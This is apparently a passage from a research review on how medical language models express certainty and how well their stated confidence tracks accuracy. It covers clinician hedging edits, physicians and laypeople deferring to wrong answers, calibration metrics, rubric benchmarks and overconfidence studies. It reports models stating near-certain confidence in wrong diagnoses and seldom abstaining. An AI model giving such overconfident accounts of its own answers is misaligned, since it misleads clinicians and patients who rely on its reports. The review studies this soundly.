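Edits could be better evidence than ratings, because clinicians make them during ordinary work and take responsibility for the result. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied notes from University of California clinics, where software drafts notes from the spoken conversation between clinician and patient and the clinician corrects them. The researchers compared 62,811 draft sections with the final versions, using a list of 536 hedging terms.

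In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. The researchers also scored the direction of each change and found that 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. The most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely".

These results suggest that the drafts overstated certainty, though length may explain part of the difference. The clinicians' replacements were longer than the wording they replaced, and longer text usually contains more hedging words. Multiplying the study's average word counts by the number of sections gives approximate total lengths, which can be used to estimate the rate of hedging in each kind of text.

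| Text | Hedging terms | Words, approximately | Hedging terms per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft wording that clinicians replaced | 6,990 | 239,000 | 2.9 |
| The wording they replaced it with | 10,381 | 342,000 | 3.0 |
| New sentences they added | 77,981 | 2,524,000 | 3.1 |

By this measure, the clinicians hedged only slightly more than the drafts did. Most of the increase came from writing more.

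The measure is crude. It counts "or" and "if" as hedging terms, and it misses a change from "likely" to "possibly", which weakens a claim without adding a hedge. Its list contains 386 terms that express doubt and only 46 that express certainty, so the study could detect added doubt more easily than added confidence.

Custom probably explains some of the edits. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection. Dermatologists' edits moved furthest towards doubt, while urologists' and endocrinologists' edits moved towards certainty on average. The shift towards doubt was also larger for one of the two software vendors than for the other, which may be because their drafts differed or because their customers had different kinds of patients.

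Zhou and colleagues did not check the edited statements against the medical record, which would be necessary to decide between the two explanations. For example, adding "likely" to a draft's "viral infection" would correct an overstatement if the test result was still pending, but would make the note less accurate if the test had already confirmed the infection.

### Citations and physicians' decisions

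An overstated answer does most harm when it changes a decision. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. After answering alone, the physicians saw a language model's answer with passages from the sources it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer.

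Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with the model, their response depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the model.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the model | At least one citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right | 17 of 50 adopted the right answer (34%) | 93 of 121 did (77%) |
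| Physician right, model wrong | 23 of 25 kept the right answer (92%) | 8 of 23 did (35%) |

The table doesn't prove that citations caused physicians to defer to the model. Physicians judged the citations after seeing the model's answer, and those who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see the citations as supporting the model's. No comparison group saw answers without citations. The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, but the difference there is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

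No source can support a wrong answer, so in those 15 cases of surrender the passage was probably on the right subject but didn't establish the answer. The same could easily happen with cardiovascular risk. A model might call a man low-risk and link to the American guideline on blood fats. The link would be genuine and relevant, but no guideline can show that he is at low risk if nobody has measured his blood pressure. One professional in the study of patient-data summaries had asked for links to sources, but links help only readers who check whether the source establishes the claim.

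### Explanations for laypeople and physicians

Patients have less knowledge than doctors to help them resist a wrong answer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 623 laypeople decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. Each participant judged 12 images with and without help from an image-recognition model, which was right about 10 of them. Some participants saw only the model's verdict and a confidence score. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret pictures.

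| Help given with the verdict | Change in accuracy when the verdict was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, but only because the verdicts were usually right. At these rates, laypeople would lose more than they gained if fewer than about 61% of the verdicts were right. The threshold for cardiovascular answers could be quite different, but eight of the eleven models in the SCORE2 benchmark chose the correct risk category less than 61% of the time.

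The explanations seldom described features that weren't in the image, but they tended to present ambiguous ones, such as a slightly uneven border, as signs of cancer. This is close to overstated certainty, although Xu, Hu and colleagues did not vary how confident the wording was. They acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that "the fluency of the answer can hide the uncertainty underneath it".

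The researchers also tested 153 primary care physicians and describe them as resilient, because wrong suggestions hardly changed their accuracy. But these physicians had the much harder task of naming the skin disease from a photograph, and without help their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen far. Medical students deferred to the model more often on the same task, so expertise does seem to offer some protection. Chanda and colleagues' physicians started from 70.8%, which left much more room for a drop, and they gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the model was wrong.

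More physicians deferred to the model when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis, and the increase was largest with written explanations (19 percentage points). A physician can therefore get an independent check on a chatbot's risk estimate by calculating the risk before reading the answer.

### How people respond to confident wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how the wording of an AI's reply affects whether people rely on it. Participants, who were bilingual in English and either French, German or Japanese, saw difficult geography questions with the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

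Participants relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. Hedging reduced reliance, but less so in Japanese. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers use hedges routinely. A word like "may" can therefore be a weaker warning in translation than in the original.

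People tend to rely even more on plain statements than on statements that express confidence. "Your risk is low" probably sounds at least as certain to a patient as "Your risk is definitely low", so correcting an overstatement requires stating the doubt, not just removing words like "definitely".

People also differ in how certain a phrase sounds. When three raters per language sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English. They disagreed most about whether a phrase was moderate or strong, a distinction that matters for judging whether an answer overstates certainty.

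The participants had little at stake and could easily look up a capital city. Someone worried about their heart has more reason to be careful, but can't look up their own risk without knowing their blood pressure and cholesterol.

### Where a calculator or an outcome is needed

Physicians' ratings are good evidence about some features of an answer and poor evidence about others.

| Question about an answer | Suitable evidence |
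|---|---|
| Does it ask for missing facts or mention what would change the conclusion? | Ratings by physicians with written criteria |
| Would the missing facts change the treatment? | Physicians' judgement, together with the guideline |
| Do the known facts determine the risk category? | A calculator, run with every plausible value of the missing inputs |
| Is the percentage right for the stated inputs? | The same calculator, run once |
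| Do people who receive an estimate of 8% have events at that rate? | Ten years of follow-up in many people |
| Does the wording make patients too confident? | An experiment with patients |

The eight physicians who classified the SCORE2 notes disagreed widely, which suggests that physicians' unaided judgments are a weak substitute for the calculator. Researchers could instead run the calculator first and give physicians the range of risks that the data allow. The physicians would then only have to judge whether the wording fits that range.

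Adding raters also improves reliability, though it is expensive. If one rater's reliability is 0.15, as in Cecil and Freedman's first round, the standard formula for averaging ratings (Spearman–Brown) implies that a study would need about 23 raters per answer to reach 0.8, a common target.

Even a large panel would not correct a bias that all its members share. For the man whose earlier stroke alone puts him at high risk on CHADS₂, the answer "he is at high risk" is fully justified, but physicians who are used to hedging might mark it down as overconfident and prefer "he may be at increased risk."

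## How can stated certainty be measured?

To check a model's stated confidence against a risk calculator, researchers must decide how close an answer has to be to count as right. If SCORE2 gives a risk of 6.0% and a model answers 6.4%, the answer is right with an allowed error of 0.5 percentage points but wrong with an allowed error of 0.2. The same stated confidence can therefore look justified or overstated depending on the allowed error.

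### Three scores for stated confidence

Suppose a model answers N questions. For answer i, let cᵢ be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The standard measure of calibration, according to Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, is the expected calibration error (ECE). In its usual form, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and calculate

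ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ is the share of those answers that are right, confₘ is their average stated confidence, and Σₘ means adding up over all the bins. The result is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is best.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and again 0 is best:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

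The AUROC, which earlier sections used for ranking patients, can also rank answers. It compares every right answer i with every wrong answer j:

AUROC = (1 / (R × W)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(cᵢ, cⱼ)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. The term s is 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two have equal confidence, and 0 if the wrong answer has the higher confidence.

If seven of ten answers are right and each has a stated confidence of 95%, all ten fall in one bin and the ECE is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. Each right answer adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.2725. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The table adds three other ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers.

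| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all ten | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.5 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 99% for the seven right answers, 90% for the three wrong ones | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 100% for five of the right answers, 40% for the other five | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

When the model states 70% confidence for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but a physician can't tell which three answers to check. In the third row, the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a physician wouldn't guess that "90% sure" means "wrong". Only the last row's confidence levels are both accurate on average and useful for judging a single answer, because the physician can concentrate on the five answers marked 40%, which include all three mistakes.

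McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, warn that the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination. The first two rows illustrate this. The score of 0.2725 is the sum of 0.25², the penalty for miscalibration, and 0.21, the penalty for giving right and wrong answers the same confidence. If a study reports only a Brier score, readers cannot tell how much of it comes from overconfidence.

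The expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleadingly low or high. If half the answers in a wide bin are 20 points too confident and the other half 20 points too cautious, the errors cancel and the bin appears perfectly calibrated. Small samples inflate the score. A model that always states 70% certainty and is right 70% of the time in the long run would still show an average gap of about 0.11 between certainty and accuracy in sets of ten answers, by chance alone.

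### Ten-year risks need a different test

None of these scores, when applied to stated confidence, shows whether a risk estimate of 8% is accurate. To check that, researchers compare predicted with observed events over ten years and usually summarize the comparison in two numbers.

Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the share of people who had an event. The calibration slope shows whether the estimates are spread too widely or too narrowly. To find it, researchers fit

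log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(r / (1 − r))

where r is the predicted risk, p is the probability of an event among people with that prediction, a is the intercept and b is the slope. A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, and above 1 they are too timid. (With b fixed at 1, the intercept a expresses calibration-in-the-large on this scale, and its ideal value is 0.)

Suppose a model estimates a 4% risk for each of 1,000 people and a 16% risk for each of another 1,000. These estimates imply 40 + 160 = 200 events. If 70 people in the lower group and 130 in the higher group have an event, the total matches and calibration-in-the-large is perfect. But the calibration slope is only 0.45. The people with a 4% estimate have an actual risk of 7%, which is above the 5% at which the American guideline recommends a statin.

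GPT-4's estimates for UK Biobank participants had the opposite problem. They were mostly too high and only somewhat too spread out. In the table given earlier, its typical estimate averages about 17%, while about 7% of the participants had an event, and the slope is roughly 0.8.

McKinney and colleagues also describe decision curve analysis, which measures whether acting on the predictions does more good than treating everyone or no one. At a treatment threshold t, the net benefit is

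TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

where N is now the number of people, TP counts those above the threshold who have an event, and FP counts those above it who don't. With the 2,000 people above and a threshold of 5%, the model selects only the higher group, for a net benefit of 0.065 − 0.435 × 0.0526, or about 0.042. Treating everyone gives 0.053. So a model with a perfect average can be worse than no model at all.

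A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated even when its risk percentages are not. If a model reproduces the Pooled Cohort Equations in 95 of 100 cases and states 95% confidence that it has done so, its confidence is calibrated, but its percentages will still be too high for many patients because the equations overestimate their risk. Conversely, a model could give well-calibrated percentages but state 95% confidence in risk categories that are right only 70% of the time. This can happen when its categories contradict its own percentages, as they did in the SCORE2 benchmark.

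### Turning words into numbers

Researchers also need to score certainty expressed in words, and the simplest way is to use a table that gives each phrase a probability. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses one from a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which averaged people's interpretations of 35 expressions ranging from "impossible" to "definite". Researchers can then apply the formulas above to these probabilities.

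Averaging readers' interpretations of a phrase hides how much they differ. Suppose four readers take "likely" to mean 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If a model's "likely" statements are right 75% of the time, the phrase is calibrated on average, but the fourth reader trusts it too much. Doctors and patients may differ in this way. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites evidence that expert panels and the public interpret probability words quite differently.

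Yeh and colleagues give each statement a distribution of probabilities. Its mean shows how confident the statement sounds on average, and its concentration shows how closely readers agree. They then calculate how surprised those readers would be to learn whether the statement was true. Wrong answers scored 2.9 when they sounded confident and readers agreed closely, and 0.5 when they sounded fairly confident but readers agreed little (lower is better). This rule is questionable for medicine because it penalizes wrong answers less when their wording is vague. A patient who hears firm reassurance in an ambiguous sentence is no safer if other people would have heard doubt.

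A phrase table also misses doubt expressed elsewhere in the sentence. "Your risk is probably low, but without your blood pressure I can't be sure" expresses more doubt than "probably" alone. Many researchers now have a second language model read the whole answer and rate how confident it sounds. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) compared such ratings with people's average ratings. GPT-5 mini's mean squared error was 385, or a typical error of about 20 points on a 100-point scale. That may be accurate enough to compare hundreds of answers, but it is too imprecise to show that a single answer overstates its certainty.

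McKinney and colleagues advise researchers to keep the judging model fixed and to have people check a sample of its ratings. They also advise choosing a judge from a different family than the models under test, because models can favour their own family's output. Yeh and colleagues checked their judges against human ratings, but all three judges (small versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral) were also among the five models they tested.

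Researchers must also decide what to compare stated confidence with. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* splits a response into separate assertions and compares how firmly each is stated with how consistently the model repeats it when asked again. Splitting suits cardiovascular answers, which often combine a clear fact ("your LDL is above the normal range") with a doubtful conclusion. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time could state it firmly and still score well.

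Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured stated certainty without the phrase table. They gave nine models simulated predictions and had them rate how likely the event was, using one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and how certain the prediction was, using another set of seven. A model scored well if its stronger phrases went with higher numbers. It lost points for using only a few of the phrases, because a model that always answers "likely" never gets the order wrong.

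This method needs no agreement about what "likely" means, but a model that exaggerates every risk can still pass. For example, a model that calls a 2% risk "likely" and a 5% risk "very likely" still ranks them correctly. The simulated risks were also too far apart for cardiovascular prevention. The two lowest were 5% and 15%, so the American guideline's 10% limit for high risk lies between them, and its 3% limit for low risk lies below both.

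Risk categories also cause problems for methods that convert words into probabilities. American physicians call a ten-year risk of 10% "high", although the same probability counts as "very unlikely" on the United Nations climate panel's scale, which defines that phrase as a probability of at most 10%. A judging model that interprets "high risk" as "this will probably happen" would therefore wrongly rate a correct answer as overstated. It needs to rate how firmly the answer assigns the category, separately from how likely the heart attack is.

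### Physician-written criteria

Scores for wording don't show whether an answer asked for the missing blood pressure. Physicians can write that requirement into a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and

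score = points for all the criteria the answer meets / total of the positive points

with negative results raised to 0.

HealthBench's seven themes include "responding under uncertainty" and "context seeking", which covers asking for missing details. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first. A user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give any more information. The rubric offers five points for suitable hedging and five for answering the query while recommending professional advice. DR. INFO, a clinical assistant made by the researchers' company, received all ten points for a reply that said it could not diagnose a headache from so little information, listed possible causes and recommended seeing a professional.

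Another example shows what a rubric can miss. A user asked for a clinic note with lifestyle advice for a 50-year-old man whose blood pressure was 142/89. DR. INFO called the reading "slightly elevated" and recommended lifestyle changes to prevent progression to high blood pressure. But 142 is already above 140, a common threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure when repeated readings confirm it. The answer still received all five marks for being correct, safe and complete, and all five for following the instructions. Neither criterion mentioned the man's missing cholesterol or smoking status.

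A language model, GPT-4.1, does the grading in HealthBench. It agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but Borgohain and Mariathas report that both rates of agreement ranged from only 55% to 75%. *GAPS* (2025) also disputes the points assigned to each criterion, because HealthBench's physicians gave no transparent reason for weighting one above another. It proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines instead. That would suit cardiovascular risk, where a guideline and a calculator can determine much of what a good answer should contain.

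In HealthBench, good content can also make up for an overconfident sentence, because all the points go into one total. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, is stricter in one respect, because it gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten criteria. But an answer could still miss every criterion about uncertainty and get credit by meeting enough of the others. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives uncertainty its own section, worth 10% or 15% of the total depending on the version, so an answer that doesn't acknowledge its limits could still score 85% or more.

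HealthBench Professional is OpenAI's successor to HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that in April 2026, physicians' written answers scored 43.7 on this benchmark, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results from September, adjusted for answer length.

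| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, although McKinney and colleagues advise against using a grader related to the models it grades. These percentages are shares of points, not of correct answers. They combine everything the rubrics cover, so a rise from 60.5% to 63.4% could come from better hedging, better facts or both.

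OpenAI collects more specific evidence from physicians, who have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how these physicians flag places where a response "may sound too confident" and how their feedback becomes new criteria. The company reports improvement in explaining uncertainty but gives no rate for overconfident answers.

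### Removing one variable at a time

A test of stated certainty about cardiovascular risk could combine these methods. The design below is one way to do so and does not come from a particular study.

Researchers start with real patients whose records contain every input PREVENT requires. They give a model the complete profile and ask for the ten-year risk, a range and a risk category. Then they remove one input, start a new session and ask again in the same words. They repeat this several times for each input. For every version of the profile, they use the PREVENT calculator to check whether the remaining inputs still determine the risk category.

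The earlier PREVENT examples show what the answer key would look like. The 55-year-old man does not smoke, and his total cholesterol is 4.8 mmol/L.

| Profile | Risk by PREVENT | Possible categories | Fault to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 55, complete | 2.9% | low | refusing to name a category |
| Age 55, smoking status removed | 2.9% or 4.3% | low or borderline | an unqualified "low" |
| Age 55, systolic pressure removed | 2.1% to 8.6% | low, borderline or intermediate | an unqualified "low" |
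| Age 40, cholesterol removed | 0.8% to 2.1% | low | refusing to name a category |

The researchers count premature commitments and needless abstentions, as *ClinDet-Bench* does:

premature commitment rate = definite categories given in undeterminable versions / all undeterminable versions

needless abstention rate = abstentions in determinable versions / all determinable versions

Evaluations need to report both the premature commitment rate and the needless abstention rate, because a model that always refuses to answer scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second. An answer such as "low if you don't smoke, borderline if you do" should count as neither fault, because it matches what the data support.

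Next, researchers check whether the model's stated range widens when they remove patient data. It should widen when they remove the 55-year-old's blood pressure, and by more than when they remove his smoking status. Since they know the value they removed, they can also check whether the range contains the risk figure calculated from the full data. If a model describes its ranges as 90% certain, about 90% of them should contain that figure. This check discourages ranges that are too narrow, while measuring the average width helps identify a model that gives everyone a range as wide as "between 1% and 40%".

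To measure certainty in a model's wording, physicians and patients could compare its answers to the complete and incomplete profiles, without knowing which is which, and choose the one that sounds more certain. They wouldn't have to agree on what probability "likely" means. If they choose the complete profile's answer only half the time, the missing input has not changed how certain the model's wording sounds.

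The right response also depends on how the patient could supply the missing information. *ClinAlign* (2026) distinguishes reducible uncertainty, which a follow-up question can resolve, from irreducible uncertainty, which requires an examination or a test. The 55-year-old can say whether he smokes, so the model should ask him. If nobody has ever measured his cholesterol, the model should recommend a blood test instead of asking for the value. (HealthBench, by contrast, uses "irreducible" only for questions that medicine can't settle.) Researchers should therefore test both cases, and tell the model whether a value was never measured or was just left out of the message.

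Some versions of the message should omit a detail that has no bearing on the risk, such as the patient's job title. If the model becomes more hesitant without that detail, it is reacting to a shorter message rather than to missing evidence. The researchers must also remove indirect clues, because if they delete a man's blood pressure but leave his prescription for a blood pressure drug, the model can reasonably infer part of what is missing.

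Deleting values from complete records doesn't fully imitate ordinary practice, because physicians don't skip tests at random. People without a cholesterol result may be younger or healthier than those with one, so a model that guesses "low risk" might be right more often in a clinic than on the altered records. Those answers would still be guesses and would still count toward the premature commitment rate.

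## Does models' stated confidence track their accuracy?

A physician could use a model's stated confidence to judge how likely an answer is to be right, which requires good calibration, or to choose which answers to check, which requires good discrimination. In the studies below, calibration varies widely across models and ways of asking, but discrimination is nearly always weak.

None of these studies follows the design in the previous section, which would remove an input from a cardiovascular profile and ask for the ten-year risk again. The closest ones have models make a prediction from a patient's record, diagnose heart disease from scans, or put a calculated risk into words. The others use multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-5.4 is the newest commercial model whose confidence was tested in any of them, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

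### Predictions from patients' records

In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the records of 300 hospital admissions. They asked it to predict whether each patient would have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and to state its confidence from 0 to 1. The records included vital signs, diagnoses and laboratory results, which were coded as low, normal, high or unknown. This task resembles a cardiovascular risk assessment more than an exam question does, because the model must weigh many measurements at once, some of which are missing.

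The researchers tried four prompts. Two included four solved examples, and two included a list of the five facts that had most influenced a conventional machine-learning model's prediction for the same patient.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 49.0% | 85.6% | 0.366 |
| Record and list of influential facts | 52.0% | 85.6% | 0.336 |
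| Record and solved examples | 68.3% | 93.7% | 0.254 |
| Record, solved examples and list | 75.3% | 93.9% | 0.202 |

The model's stated confidence changed little unless the prompt contained examples. Adding the list to the examples raised its accuracy by seven percentage points but its confidence by only 0.2. When given the record alone, the model identified none of the patients with kidney injury. Its scores were the same as those of a model that answers "no" for every patient, yet its average confidence was 86%.

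The model grew more confident from the first prompt to the last, but its accuracy rose faster, so the calibration error fell by almost half. The smaller error doesn't necessarily show that the model got better at assessing itself.

Qwen's stated confidence was also a poor guide to which of its predictions were wrong. Dasula and colleagues sorted the patients into three groups by the certainty of the conventional model's predictions. With solved examples in the prompt, Qwen's accuracy ranged from 54% to 74% across the groups, while its mean confidence stayed between 93.4% and 94.3%. Its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.53 for telling right predictions from wrong ones, barely better than guessing. The researchers conclude that stated confidence is useless as a signal of uncertainty on this kind of data. That is fair for this model on this task, but they tested only one small model, which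 is now old.

### Diagnoses from heart scans

The benchmark *CardioLens* (2026) uses heart MRI scans from 585 patients at a Beijing hospital. In one experiment, two open models, Gemma-4-31B and InternVL3.5-38B, started with moving images of the beating heart and could request up to three other types of scan before choosing a diagnosis. The task was diagnosis rather than risk estimation, but the choice between committing to an answer and asking for another test also matters in prevention.

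| | Gemma-4-31B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 40.3% | 21.4% |
| Mean confidence when right | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 89.9% | 97.5% |

Both models were about as confident in their wrong diagnoses as in their right ones. Gemma was overconfident by about 50 percentage points and InternVL by about 76.

The models' confidence also grew with every scan they requested. InternVL's average confidence rose from 81% at the start to 99% after a third request, although it correctly diagnosed only 13.3% of the cases in which it made three requests. Those cases may have been the hardest, so the extra scans did not necessarily make its diagnoses worse, but its confidence still far exceeded its accuracy. A model that misinterprets a patient's cholesterol result could likewise become more confident in the wrong risk category.

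In a separate test on 98 patients, a radiologist who saw 32 images per patient and no medical history chose the right one of three broad diagnoses 98% of the time. Gemma was right 38% of the time with the same images, so poor images do not explain the errors. *CardioLens* also includes diagnostic results for GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but it reports confidence only for the two open models.

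### Putting a risk and its uncertainty into words

A clinic could avoid some of these errors by calculating the risk with other software and using a language model only to explain the result. The model would then have to express how likely the event is and how certain the estimate is. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested both using the simulated predictions and fixed lists of phrases described in the previous section. Their scenarios included cancer and severe drug allergy but no heart disease.

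GPT-5.4 was very good at expressing likelihood. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for choosing stronger phrases for higher probabilities, and it always chose the same phrase for the same input. Qwen3-32B came second with 0.78. But no model scored above 0.40 on certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37.

The models nearly always described the estimates as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", however much the simulated values varied. For a simulated risk of 15%, 95% of the values fall between about 7% and 28% in the least certain version, and between about 13% and 17% in the most certain version. If these were ten-year risks, the narrower range would be entirely above the 10% at which the American guideline recommends a high-intensity statin, while the wider range would leave the decision open. A model that calls both estimates "somewhat certain" overstates the certainty of the first and understates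 that of the second, so it is poorly calibrated but not consistently overconfident.

The models did no better when the prompt stated the most likely value and a measure of the estimate's precision, which they otherwise had to work out from 100 sample values. The arithmetic therefore does not seem to be the obstacle, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty choosing the words.

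The low certainty scores are partly due to the scoring method. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the simulated values, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. They also acknowledge that avoiding "completely certain" lowers a model's score but may be sensible in a medical setting.

When they described the likelihood of events in words, all nine models overstated it, judging by published interpretations of the phrases they used, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one percentage point on average.

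### A false warning and a missing answer

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond when medical questions are made less certain. Five models answered 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers then repeated the questions with warnings of increasing strength, the strongest of which said that the information "may be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis".

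In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the right answer in the list with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". A model could then avoid a mistake only by choosing that option.

| Model | Accuracy, original question | Confidence, original question | Confidence, strongest warning | Chose "insufficient information", right answer deleted | Confidence, right answer deleted |
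|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 89.5% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 89.5% | 15.6% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 97.1% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

On the original questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, while the other four models were overconfident by 12 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5 gave about one in five of its wrong answers with high confidence (80% or more), compared with five in six for GPT-4o and nearly all for Mistral. GPT-5's lower overall confidence accounts for part of this difference.

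The warnings barely changed the models' confidence. Leaving it unchanged was appropriate because the warnings were misleading. The questions contained the same information as before, and the models answered them about as accurately. Tahermazandarani and colleagues instead regard the small change as a failure to take uncertainty into account. A fairer test would remove a fact that the answer depends on.

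Deleting the right answer lowered GPT-5's confidence by 12 points, but it still chose a wrong answer 81% of the time. GPT-4o abstained twice as often, yet it made more than twice as many confident mistakes (42.8% of all its answers, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5). GPT-5 would be safer for a physician who checks every answer below 80% confidence, since this would catch most of its mistakes, but a patient who sees only the answer would be better off with GPT-4o because it abstains more often.

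The results for LLaMA-3 contain an error, because the paper reports more confident wrong answers (82.8%) than wrong answers of any kind (79.8%). But the model's mean confidence is at least 96% in both tables, so it did not become less sure when the right answer was removed.

### "None of the Above" or "I don't know"

The replacement option in that experiment was also slightly inaccurate. The question still contained enough information, and only the correct answer was missing from the options, so a well-informed physician would have looked for "none of these". *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this wording matters by testing 17 models on three sets of medical questions. One set came from *JAMA Clinical Challenges*, published cases in which a specialist must decide what to do next. The researchers recorded only the models' choices and did not ask for their confidence.

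When the answer options for the JAMA cases did not include the right answer, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. When "I don't know" replaced that option, the model chose it 25% of the time, and when "I need assistance" replaced it, 20% of the time. In all the remaining cases, it chose a wrong course of action. GPT-4o and most of the open models also abstained less often when the option was "I don't know" or "I need assistance" than when it was "None of the Above".

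Some of this preference is defensible, because "None of the Above" was true and "I don't know" might have been false. That does not excuse choosing a wrong treatment, which is worse than either of those answers.

Guo and colleagues also gave the models both "None of the Above" and "I don't know" as answer options. Across the three sets of questions, the models chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. These averages include several very small models, but the largest ones did not choose "I don't know" more often. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time and GPT-4o less than 3%.

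The paper also warns that merely offering "I don't know" as an answer option can lead models to choose more wrong answers, but the evidence is mixed. The option increased GPT-5.2's wrong choices by three percentage points on the JAMA cases but reduced them by two on American licensing questions.

Models abstained less often when the researchers listed more wrong answers, although the number should have made no difference. With each wrong answer added, GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy. Within several model families, the larger models gained more in accuracy than in willingness to abstain. GPT-5.2 was also quick to give a definite answer in *ClinDet-Bench*.

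Both studies gave the models an explicit way to abstain. An ordinary conversation about heart risk doesn't list that option, so the model has to mention a missing blood pressure reading without being prompted.

### Dangerous mistakes that models repeat

A physician who distrusts a model's stated confidence might instead ask the same question several times, assuming that the answers will vary when the model is uncertain. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using 34 models and 200 written radiology questions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong answers could plausibly cause serious harm or delay if someone acted on them. The researchers call these high-risk errors.

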